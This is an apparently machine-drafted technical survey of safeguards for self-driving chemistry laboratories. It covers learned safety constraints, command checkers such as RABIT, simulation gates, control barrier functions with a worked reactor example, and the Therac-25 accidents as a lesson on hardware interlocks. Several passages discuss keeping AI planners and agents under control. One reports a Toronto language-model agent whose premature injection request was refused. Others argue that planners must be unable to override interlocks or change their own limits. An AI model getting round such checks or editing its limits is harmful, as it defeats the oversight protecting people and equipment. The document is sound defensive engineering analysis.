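The worst of these limits is that a learned constraint needs a measurement from each experiment, and the obvious measurement can miss the danger. In a cooled reactor, the obvious measurement is temperature, but the danger often lies in unreacted reagent, which a thermometer does not detect while the cooling works. In the earlier example, the 40 °C run could get hotter after a cooling failure than the 60 °C run, because more of its reagent was left. SafeOpt with a limit on measured temperature would record the 40 °C run as safer and expand the safe set in that direction. A laboratory could avoid this by measuring the unreacted fraction during the run and placing the limit on the calculated worst-case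 temperature. Its staff would have to recognize the problem themselves, because SafeOpt's guarantee does not cover whether the limit is on the right quantity.

A measured temperature also has error. If the thermocouple reads 5 °C low, every measurement that enters the model is wrong by the same amount. SafeOpt treats measurement error as random scatter around the truth, but a constant offset does not average out over more experiments. LoSBO covers an offset only if $E$ was chosen to allow for one that large.

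Errors of this size matter because the best conditions often lie right at a limit. In Krishnamoorthy's simulation at the higher feed rate, the most profitable operation was with unreacted A at exactly 0.12, and the optimizer settled there. Hickman and colleagues included a test function whose best feasible points all lie along the boundary, and one version of their algorithm moves infeasible candidates onto the boundary to examine conditions there. This is efficient and may be harmless when the limit is a solvent's boiling point. With a thermal limit, however, a successful campaign spends much of its time where a small error in the sensor, the controller or the formula is enough to exceed the limit. A margin helps but reduces yield somewhat, and the person who sets it usually also wants a high yield.

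Equipment also changes during a campaign. Standard SafeOpt adds conditions to its safe set but never removes them, which is correct if the function never changes. In a real reactor, deposits build up on the cooling surface and pumps wear, so a condition that was safe on Monday can be unsafe by Friday and still be in the safe set. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list equipment drift among the common ways real campaigns depart from the standard setting, and count such changes over time among the field's open problems. Repeating a known safe condition every day and stopping if the result has changed would detect some of this drift.

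Sudden failures are harder still to handle, because all these algorithms treat the safety of an experiment as a function of the conditions $x$ that the optimizer chooses. A coolant pump can seize at any permitted $x$, and no amount of data from runs with a working pump will show what happens without one. The permitted failure probability $\delta$ does not include a seized pump, because $\delta$ covers only the chance that noisy measurements mislead the model. A risk calculation therefore cannot use $\delta$ as the bound's probability of failure on demand when the initiating event is a broken pump.

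A bound can still reduce the harm from such a failure if it limits the energy in the vessel, as the constraint on temperature and concentration does. That constraint assumes that the cooling will fail. It is cruder than SafeOpt and wastes a good part of the search space, but it protects better against a seized pump, provided that the value used for the heat of reaction is correct and the software applies the limit.

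A bound inside the optimizer cannot respond to a failure during an experiment, because the optimizer makes only one decision per experiment. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, a result came back about once an hour. If the coolant pump stops five minutes after such an experiment begins, the optimizer will not make another decision for most of an hour. A runaway reaction can be over long before that, so whatever stops it has to be on the reactor. Control barrier functions can respond faster than the optimizer because they correct commands continuously while a process runs, but like the optimizer, they depend on working sensors and software.

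## Software that checks commands before the equipment obeys

An optimizer makes one decision per experiment, but the equipment needs many commands to carry it out: open a door, pick up a vial, weigh out 5 mg, close the door, heat to 60 °C. Any of these can be wrong even if the optimizer's proposal was sensible. A program that checks every command before it reaches the equipment has more chances to catch a mistake, and it can use facts that an optimizer usually ignores, such as whether the door is open. How well it works as a safeguard depends on how much it can find out about the laboratory and what it can still do after something goes wrong.

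### The rules of the Hein Lab

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry. A six-axis robot arm moves vials between a device that weighs out solids, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a heated shaker and a hotplate, and researchers control everything with short Python scripts. Small mistakes in a script can be expensive. The weighing device's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer left out the command to open it.

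Firmware, the permanent software inside a device, could already cap the temperature of the lab's hotplate, but the firmware in one device could not prevent a collision with another. Programmers also wrote checks into their scripts, such as refusing a dose above 10 mg, but these were scattered and easy to forget. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) gathered such checks into a single program, RABIT, which sits between the scripts and the devices.

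The rules come from three months of recorded commands, the lab's existing scripts and conversations with its researchers. Eleven should apply to most self-driving laboratories. For example, the arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a temperature or stirring speed may not exceed a preset threshold. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid goes into a container only if it already contains a solid.

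RABIT keeps a record of the state of each device, such as whether its door is open or whether the gripper holds a vial. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true when it ends. For each command, RABIT works as follows:

1. It compares the command's preconditions with the recorded state. If one is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
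2. If the command moves a robot arm and a simulator is available, it checks the arm's path for collisions with equipment, walls and the ground.
3. It works out the state that the command should produce.
4. It lets the command through and then asks the devices for their actual state.
5. If the actual state differs from the expected one, it assumes that a device has malfunctioned and stops the experiment.

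If a script sends the arm into the weighing device without opening the door, the first step blocks the move. If the script opens the door but the door jams, the command passes the first step and the last step detects the fault, as long as the device reports the door's position correctly. The checks add about 0.03 seconds to a command, and the simulator adds about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphical display.

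### Sixteen deliberate bugs

For the main test, the team built a cheap replica of the laboratory with two educational robot arms and mock devices, some of them cardboard. A collaborator acted as a careless beginner and made 16 unsafe changes to working scripts by deleting commands, changing their order or entering bad coordinates. RABIT caught 8 of them at first and 12 after the team modified it, and adding the simulator brought the total to 13. There were no false alarms at any point.

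One of the problems RABIT missed was a collision between the two arms. Each arm used its own coordinate system, so RABIT could not compare their positions. The team tried to convert both to a shared system, but the average error was 3 cm, too much for two arms working over the same rack of vials. They settled for either letting only one arm move at a time or using a virtual wall to give each arm its own space.

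In another, the script omitted the command for the arm to pick up its vial, and the experiment ran to the end without one. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so RABIT could not detect that it was empty, and better rules would not have helped. In a heated reaction, a magnetic stirrer's motor can likewise report the correct speed while the stir bar rattles in a corner of the flask. The poor mixing then makes cooling much weaker than the software assumes.

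Two further misses came from wrong assumptions about the arm. RABIT used the arm's own dimensions without accounting for the vial it was holding, and the vial smashed into the platform. The team corrected this. In the second case, which the simulator caught, one arm silently skipped a move to a position it could not reach and went on to the next, which could take it through an obstacle that the skipped move was meant to avoid.

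The original 8 out of 16 is probably a better guide to how often RABIT would catch new mistakes than the later 13 out of 16, because the team improved the program on the same bugs it then used to score it. The devices' own protections and the checks in the scripts also stayed on during the test. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading the detection rate as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in practice. But even without the simulator, the modified version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment.

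None of the 16 bugs involved a reaction overheating. RABIT's temperature rule only limits the set point that a script can send to the hotplate, so it allows 60 °C even if the reaction in the flask is about to run away. RABIT also doesn't account for people standing nearby.

The software's checks all rely on device descriptions entered during setup, so one wrong entry can defeat several checks at once. A Hein Lab researcher took about three hours to enter the descriptions, and the team took four more to correct them. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus.

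### After the alarm

RABIT stops the experiment when it finds a violation, because the Hein Lab's researchers recommended this. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping can also be dangerous, since somebody may bump into an arm that has frozen while holding a volatile substance. In such cases they suggest moving to a fail-safe state instead.

Stopping safely is harder when a reaction is under way. RABIT halts a script by raising a Python error, which blocks the next command but does not cancel those already sent. A hotplate that has received a set point will normally keep heating, and a syringe pump halfway through a long delivery may well finish it. A safe halt has to stop the heat and the feed while keeping the stirrer and the coolant running. This requires a working connection to all four devices, but a lost connection may be the reason for the stop.

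False alarms are the other problem. When the team visited the Berlinguette Lab, a materials and chemistry laboratory at the same university, the staff said they had stopped using safety sensors because false alarms and malfunctions could be frequent, though they still wanted more protection for people and equipment. If a campaign sends 500 commands a day and one in a thousand sets off a false alarm, the laboratory loses a run every two days, and somebody will eventually disconnect the sensor. RABIT's record of no false alarms is therefore valuable, although a short trial on a few scripts cannot show whether that record would last a year.

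### Permission to act

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system at the University of Toronto that controls what a language-model agent may do. The agent chose which samples to run on an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the molecules in them by mass, but it had no direct access to the instrument. A researcher first approved limits for the campaign, including the permitted method and the number of injections, and then separately switched the agent on. Each request had to pass checks on the laboratory's server and more checks on the instrument's computer.

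The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on. Most of the others were stopped for bookkeeping reasons, such as a sample already being in the queue or another session using the instrument. During one stretch of more than eight hours, the agent submitted 13 samples without a message from any researcher. This is good evidence that such checks can work on a real instrument overnight.

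The campaign also showed that approved limits could be changed without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The higher limit did no harm because the campaign used only 20 injections. But a temperature limit kept in the same kind of record would have been just as easy to change, and the checks would have enforced the new value.

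The emergency stop, which nobody used during the campaign, refuses further submissions. Its check runs in the same process as the agent's other tools. That seems adequate for an instrument that injects tiny samples, but a heated reactor would need a stop that keeps working if that process crashes. Liu and colleagues state that their checks are operational and do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

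*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed check of equipment, applied to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. The software examines an experiment before it starts and checks the live state of the devices before each command. It allows a request to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe range and its calibration is valid. The calibration check addresses a weakness of RABIT, which does not verify what a device reports. The check still cannot detect a thermometer that went wrong the day after its last calibration.

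### Simulate first

*Safe-SDL*, which appeared in February 2026, proposes to check the physical consequences of commands as well as their form. It starts with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. In a laboratory, this is the set of states $x$ for which

$$c_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } i.$$

The state includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions and material stocks. If a vessel must stay below 80 °C, one constraint is $T - 80 \le 0$. This resembles the known constraints a chemist can give an optimizer, but it applies to the vessel's actual temperature, so it also covers a vessel that overheats during a permitted experiment.

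Before executing an operation, the system logs the request, locks the equipment involved and simulates the operation on a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that sensors keep up to date. It then checks the whole simulated path against the constraints, because a vessel can start and finish at a safe temperature but exceed the limit in between. The equipment acts only after this check, and the system then confirms the result. *Safe-SDL* compares this process to a database transaction, which either completes or changes nothing, but the comparison is only partly apt because a laboratory cannot undo the mixing of two reagents.

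*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an AI planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, so the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. A good check should do this, but there is little evidence beyond the example, and the paper leaves empirical deployment results to future versions.

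The best practical evidence on simulation comes from VERID, a Google system that draws on *Safe-SDL*. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) required every block of commands to pass a simulation that starts from the current state of a pipetting robot. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed with seven tips and left the eighth dry.

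The new plan passed the simulation but introduced an error. Mixing had coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, and the film later washed into the samples, adding about 41% to the intended dose. The simulator tracks volumes, positions and time, but it did not model liquid films on plastic. The agent found the cause afterwards through a series of control measurements. Delley and colleagues were using only food colouring and water, so they lost some data. If the liquid had been the limiting reagent in an exothermic reaction, 41% more of it could have raised the adiabatic temperature rise by almost the same proportion.

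### A barrier function for a reactor

Simulation happens before a command is executed. While a process is running, *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function to continuously correct commands that would take the process past a limit. The function $h(x)$ is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the limit. For a vessel that must not exceed 80 °C, an obvious choice is $h = 80 - T$, the number of degrees left before the temperature $T$ reaches the limit.

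The method also needs a model of how the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $f(x)$ is what the process does by itself and $g(x)\,u$ is the effect of the command $u$. A command is acceptable if

$$\nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The first two terms sum to the rate of change of the margin $h$. The function $\alpha$ grows with the margin, and a common choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. The inequality therefore lets the vessel warm fairly quickly far from the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it gets there.

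If the planner's command $u_{AI}$ satisfies the inequality, the controller passes it on unchanged. If not, the controller replaces it with the closest command that does:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{AI}\|^2.$$

For a reactor, let $q(T)$ be the heat production and $u$ the cooling, both in watts per kilogram, and let $c$ be the heat capacity, 2,000 J per kilogram per kelvin. The temperature then rises at the rate $(q - u)/c$, and the inequality becomes

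$$u \ge q(T) - c\gamma\,(80 - T).$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$ per second, $c\gamma$ is 2 W/kg for each degree of margin. Suppose the reaction produces 25 W/kg at 70 °C, with 10 degrees of margin, and the planner sets cooling to zero to finish sooner. The inequality requires at least $25 - 2 \times 10 = 5$ W/kg of cooling, so the controller applies that much. This is close to the planner's setting, and the vessel warms by 0.6 °C a minute.

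Now suppose the vessel reaches 80 °C. By the usual rule of thumb, heat production has doubled to 50 W/kg. There is no margin left, so the inequality requires at least 50 W/kg of cooling. If the jacket can remove at most 30 W/kg, no permitted command keeps the vessel safe. Even at full cooling, the vessel gains a net 20 W/kg and warms by 0.6 °C a minute, then faster as the reaction speeds up.

The trouble actually starts earlier, as the following figures for the same reactor show (they ignore the reagent that the reaction uses up):

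| Temperature | Heat production | Cooling the inequality requires | Effect of full cooling, 30 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 12.5 W/kg | None | Vessel cools |
| 70 °C | 25 W/kg | 5 W/kg | Vessel cools |
| 75 °C | 35 W/kg | 25 W/kg | Vessel warms |
| 78 °C | 44 W/kg | 40 W/kg, unavailable | Vessel warms |
| 80 °C | 50 W/kg | 50 W/kg, unavailable | Vessel warms |

Above about 73 °C, where heat production reaches 30 W/kg, even full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising. At 75 °C the reactor is therefore already out of control, even though the controller can still satisfy the inequality.

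A function is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe region has at least one permitted command that satisfies the inequality. The function $80 - T$ fails this test, but a limit of 72 °C passes it because heat production there is about 29 W/kg. *Safe-SDL* gives this condition and notes that the method assumes the controls have enough influence over the process. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says more generally that when a filter can alter commands, its designers must state whether the intervention is physically possible.

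Setting the limit at 72 °C requires knowing the reaction's kinetics, and so how much heat it produces at each temperature. If the real reaction produced 50% more heat than the model predicts, the point of no return would be at about 67 °C, and a controller with a limit of 72 °C would let the vessel pass it. A plant that has made the same product for years can measure these values, but a discovery campaign that changes the solvent or the catalyst several times a day usually won't have them. *Safe-SDL* says that new reactions may need conservative assumptions about heat release until experiments give better values. SafeOpt has a similar difficulty, since its guarantee depends on a property of a function that nobody knows yet.

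In practice, a conservative assumption would mean using small quantities, dilute solutions or a slow feed. These make the barrier function more likely to work, but they also remove much of the danger by themselves.

### A verified program or a physical interlock

*Safe-SDL* would run its barrier functions on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, below the software that plans and coordinates the experiments. This is much stronger than a check inside a Python script. The program can stay small because it only has to read sensors, apply limits and refuse or correct commands. Engineers can then use model checking, in which a tool goes through every possible sequence of inputs in a model of the system. Ordinary testing cannot cover every sequence. Model checking could show, for example, that the program always orders the heater off within a second of a reading above the limit. For robots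 that run on large general-purpose AI models, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly proposes a separate gate that no plan can bypass, which it calls the last line of defense.

The best argument for such a program is that it can recognize dangers a simple device cannot. A thermal cutoff responds to one temperature. If a robot adds an incompatible reagent to a cool flask, or a pump keeps feeding a flask whose stirrer has stopped, the cutoff does nothing until the flask gets too hot. An engineer can wire relays to block a few such combinations, but hardly hundreds, and not ones that change with the recipe. A program can also make a small correction where a cutoff would end the experiment. Fewer lost experiments would give the staff less reason to disconnect the program, which is what happened to the sensors in the Berlinguette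 Lab.

*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the verified part is typically a small fraction of a system's code, and that sensor drivers and communications often rely on ordinary testing. Model checkers also work on a simplified version of a continuous process, which may differ from the real one. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King distinguishes whether a scientific simulation solves its equations correctly from whether they are the right equations. Similarly, a proof that a program enforces a limit of 72 °C is not evidence that 72 °C is the right limit for the solvent in use.

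In August 2026, King wrote that interlocks should limit the equipment independently of the AI planner, that emergency stops must be independent of the AI system, and that even the most capable planner "should be physically unable to override a safety interlock." *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly calls for interlocks and emergency stops that remain effective if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails.

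Both positions take the safety decision away from the planner and call for several layers of protection. King also calls for machine-readable hazard models to restrict what an AI system may do, because it can combine permitted operations into a dangerous sequence. *Safe-SDL* relies on rupture discs and relief valves, rather than verified software, to protect high-pressure equipment if the entire control system fails.

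It is still disputed whether a program can count as an interlock in King's sense. The word "physically" does not have to exclude software, and industrial plants already use certified safety logic that relies heavily on it. The practical test is whether the planner, or anything it can reach, can change the program or its limits. If new firmware or a new limits file can arrive over the laboratory network, the planner may be able to override the program, however good the proof. The program comes much closer to meeting King's demand if any change requires a technician with a key at the cabinet. The rule should cover people too, because, as the Toronto campaign shows, a researcher in a hurry may be the one who changes a limit.

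Existing equipment often fails this test without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues observe that many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, even if a script commands it, while other devices only raise a warning and leave the response to the software that controls them. If that software is missing the line of code that responds to the warning, there is no protection. Manufacturers rarely document which kind a device is, so a laboratory has to find out for each one, preferably by testing it with an empty vessel.

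A program on separate hardware also needs its own sensors. In *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a simulated chemical plant, eleven interlocks act on the plant's true simulated state, while the ordinary controls receive measurements that may be noisy or biased. A faulty sensor can therefore disrupt the controls without affecting the interlocks. A real laboratory has no access to the true state, and the nearest equivalent is a second thermometer with its own wiring, which can also fail.

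Even with good sensors, the program can only give orders, and *OperAItor* cautions that a protective command does not guarantee the physical response. In a laboratory, the valve may be stuck or the coolant pump may have seized. A verified program would then order full cooling correctly and on time, but the reactor would receive none. To protect against that failure, the laboratory needs another way to act, such as a contactor that cuts the heater's power and a feed valve that a spring closes when the valve loses power. These stop further heat and reagent from going in, but the reagent already in the vessel continues to react.

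## Therac-25, a machine whose hardware interlocks were replaced by software

In late 1982, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, began selling a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects. An older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but injured nobody, because its hardware interlocks kept the beam off. The two machines therefore allow an unusually direct comparison between software checks and physical ones.

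No authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They could identify the software fault behind only three of the six overdoses, and learned nothing about the background of the software's only programmer.

### The machine and its predecessors

A medical accelerator can treat a shallow tumour with a beam of electrons. To treat deeper tissue, it fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 did both, which saved a hospital the cost of a second machine. In electron mode, magnets swept a thin beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe strength. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed a large share of them.

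The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable. One position put the scanning magnets in the beam's path, and another put the target and filter there. A third held a mirror for aiming with ordinary light, during which the beam was supposed to stay off. The main hazard was that the machine might fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position and hit the patient with a concentrated beam.

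AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older CGR machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its standard safety features. In the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine.

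AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The computer both moved the turntable and read three small switches to check that it was in the right place. Some hardware protection remained, including a system that cut the power after certain equipment faults, but no device outside the software confirmed that the turntable matched the beam. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies make this choice because they think hardware backups are not worth the expense, or because they trust software more. The reasoning has some appeal because software doesn't wear out as a relay can.

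AECL's March 1983 safety analysis relied on the same reasoning. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. In their tree, computer errors could come only from faulty components or random disturbances such as alpha particles. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and justified neither number.

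### Six overdoses and two known faults

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of radiation dose then in use. The estimates for the six accidents are far higher:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of one arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Died of cancer in November; the overdose had ruined a hip |
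| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 rads; AECL measured 25,000 in a test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

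Both accidents at Tyler began with a typing mistake. Most patients there received X-rays, so the operator was used to typing "x" for the mode, and she did so for two patients who needed electrons. Each time she noticed and corrected the entry. The software then failed as follows:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the mode, set the beam for X-rays and began to adjust the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
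3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line within those 8 seconds.
4. The program was supposed to watch for such edits during the delay. It did so only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first of several magnet adjustments, so it missed the change.
5. Another routine, which ran at the same time, read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
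6. The screen showed the corrected entry and "beam ready", but the beam still had its X-ray settings.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. The beam setting and the turntable position were each valid on their own, but the software apparently did not check that they matched.

In the March accident, the machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. The intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator, who had seen many harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who was getting up from the table in pain when the second dose hit him.

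The software had an automatic shutdown for excessive radiation, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. By then the patient had received the overdose. Under layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), that shutdown would fail the test of effectiveness even if it worked as designed.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and the clinic resumed treating patients. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it.

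The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 came from a different fault. While the machine prepared for treatment, a routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator had put the turntable in the aiming position to line up the patient, and he gave the command to set up for treatment when the counter was at zero. The program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with only the mirror in its path.

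AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value each time instead of adding to it. The software interlock had worked on 255 of every 256 passes, and ordinary testing could easily miss the one on which it failed.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students arrived, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble might disappear for months. Borger found that beginners edited the settings in unusual ways and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. This was the same editing fault that had killed two patients at Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

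This is strong evidence for independent hardware. The Therac-20's circuits did not depend on the keyboard routines, and their designers had to know only which state of the beam was dangerous, not foresee the race condition. The comparison has limits, since the machines differed in other ways and nobody reported the counter fault on the Therac-20. For the editing fault, though, Leveson and Turner leave little doubt that the circuits kept the students' mistakes harmless.

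The blown fuses were also a warning, but the centre had been used to them ever since it acquired the machine. An interlock can hide a fault by preventing its consequences, and people then conclude that the software is fine. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, but the code's good record was partly due to hardware that the new machine did not have. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, rather than of the software itself. A laboratory that copies a proven control script to a new reactor makes the same mistake if the old reactor had a cutoff and the new one has none.

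### The hardware that came later

AECL had several chances to add an independent check before anyone died of an overdose. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant to the clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple sensor that would report the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install one. It also described an interlock that the Vancouver clinic had added to its own machine as redundant. (The users disagreed, reasonably enough, since a backup is supposed to be redundant until something fails.)

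AECL blamed a faulty switch at Hamilton, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the way the computer read the switches and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, suspects that the figure came from combining a switch's typical failure probability, about $10^{-5}$, with those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and this one left out the software. When a patient at Yakima developed a strange striped burn three months later, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of AECL's figure.

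In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Nobody had installed it by January 1987. An AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose. The circuit, at least, could have shut off the beam even if nobody knew about the counter.

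The final plan of July 1987 included that circuit and the potentiometer. It also added interlocks that kept the beam off in X-ray mode unless the target and filter were in place, and a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts moved. A new safety analysis treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If software started an accident, the analysts did not count on other software to stop it, much as LOPA treats common-cause failures. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled scanning and beam energy and found no incorrect path through it, but could not say with much confidence that it was reliable. AECL therefore added computer-independent interlocks for those functions.

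Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, objects to assigning probabilities to specific software flaws. To estimate how often a flaw will cause an accident, engineers would have to know enough about it to fix it. This is a serious objection to any LOPA that assigns a low failure probability to a checking program. An analyst can avoid the problem by giving the program no credit for reducing risk, which undervalues good software but requires no invented number.

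Hardware can also fail unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* describes a 2001 accident in Poland. The accelerator was a licensed version of the French Neptune, on which the Therac-6 was based. A faulty diode had disabled a safety interlock without anyone noticing. When a fuse in the dose-monitoring system also failed, the display showed a dose rate below normal while the machine delivered many times the intended dose. Five patients suffered radiation injuries. The report points to a later international standard that requires a test of the overdose protection before or between treatments. The Therac-20 in Chicago was unintentionally tested in this way whenever a new class started.

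Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents only on a software error. Repairing each flaw did not make the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug." They also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its poor software engineering and its unrealistic risk assessments. Blaming only the missing interlocks would be the same mistake. If AECL had properly investigated the first burn in Georgia, it might have protected later patients without changing the machine, for instance by telling clinics to stop using it.

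### How far the comparison with a laboratory goes

A self-driving laboratory can fail in almost the same way as the Therac-25 did at Tyler. Suppose an optimizer proposes a reaction in water at 95 °C, and a chemist changes the solvent to tetrahydrofuran during setup. If one routine reads the new solvent and another keeps the old temperature, the laboratory will heat the tetrahydrofuran far past its boiling point. A check in the same program may miss the error because it may read the same outdated value. A separate checker such as RABIT, which queries the devices for their actual state, is more likely to catch the mismatch.

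A laboratory program that retries automatically is the equivalent of the Therac-25's proceed key. At Hamilton, the display showed no dose, so the operator tried five times. Similarly, if a pump delivers a reagent but a faulty sensor doesn't detect it, the program will add the reagent again. Automatic retries are convenient for an overnight campaign, and they are usually the right response.

Laboratories are also likely to trust software because it has worked so far. Leveson notes that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Even a perfect record can be weak evidence of safety. A system that causes an accident in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. The Tyler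 clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, and in that time the operator became faster at the keyboard. An optimizer changes its conditions on purpose, so a clean record is even weaker evidence that the next experiment will be safe.

A modern laboratory would probably write better code than the Therac-25's, but that might not help much. Leveson says that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, which makes the Therac-25 an exception. In a laboratory, the typical failure would be a program that correctly enforces the wrong temperature limit.

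An interlock can also have the wrong limit, and here Therac-25 is a weaker comparison for a laboratory. AECL's engineers could have described the dangerous state, X-ray current without the target and filter in place, before the first treatment. It was the same for every patient, and a position sensor could detect it. The dangerous temperature of a new reaction mixture, however, may be unknown. If a new catalyst allows decomposition to begin at 70 °C, a cutoff set at 80 °C can work as designed and still act too late. Switching off an accelerator also ends the exposure at once, whereas a reaction can keep heating itself after the heater is off. One advantage of the laboratory is that nobody needs to stand next to the reactor.

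The Therac-25 is therefore poor evidence that an interlock can protect people from unknown chemistry, but much better evidence for interlocks on equipment, where the limits are known in advance. A vessel's rated pressure and a heating bath's maximum safe temperature, for example, do not change when the optimizer picks a new recipe.

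## Laboratory heaters and the independent temperature cutoff

Several laboratory hotplates have started fires while switched off. On April 2, 2014, a closed 250 mL flask of hexane and a stirring hotplate were in a fume hood in an empty room at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The stirrer was on and the heat control was off, but the plate heated anyway. The boiling solvent exploded, throwing parts of the hood's sash across the room, and a fire followed. Investigators first suspected a vacuum pump, but forensic analysis showed that the hotplate had begun to heat by itself.

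*Catching up with runaway hot plates* (Pickel, Mathews and Brown, 2019) explains this failure and lists similar ones. The table combines some of its cases with details from a University of Pennsylvania safety notice.

| Reported | Place | Hotplate | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Corning PC-420 | Heated while off | Fire in a fume hood |
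| April 2014 | Oak Ridge | Fisher Isotemp | Heated while off | Explosion and fire |
| July 2014 | Pennsylvania | Corning PC-320 | Probably heated while off, overnight | Fire in a fume hood |
| January 2015 | Oak Ridge | Cimarec | Heated while off | Found before it did damage |
| January 2016 | Pennsylvania | Corning PC-420D | Shot past its 80 °C target | Small fire, quickly put out |
| December 2017 | North Dakota State University | Not identified | Heated while off | Large fire, smoke damage to the building |

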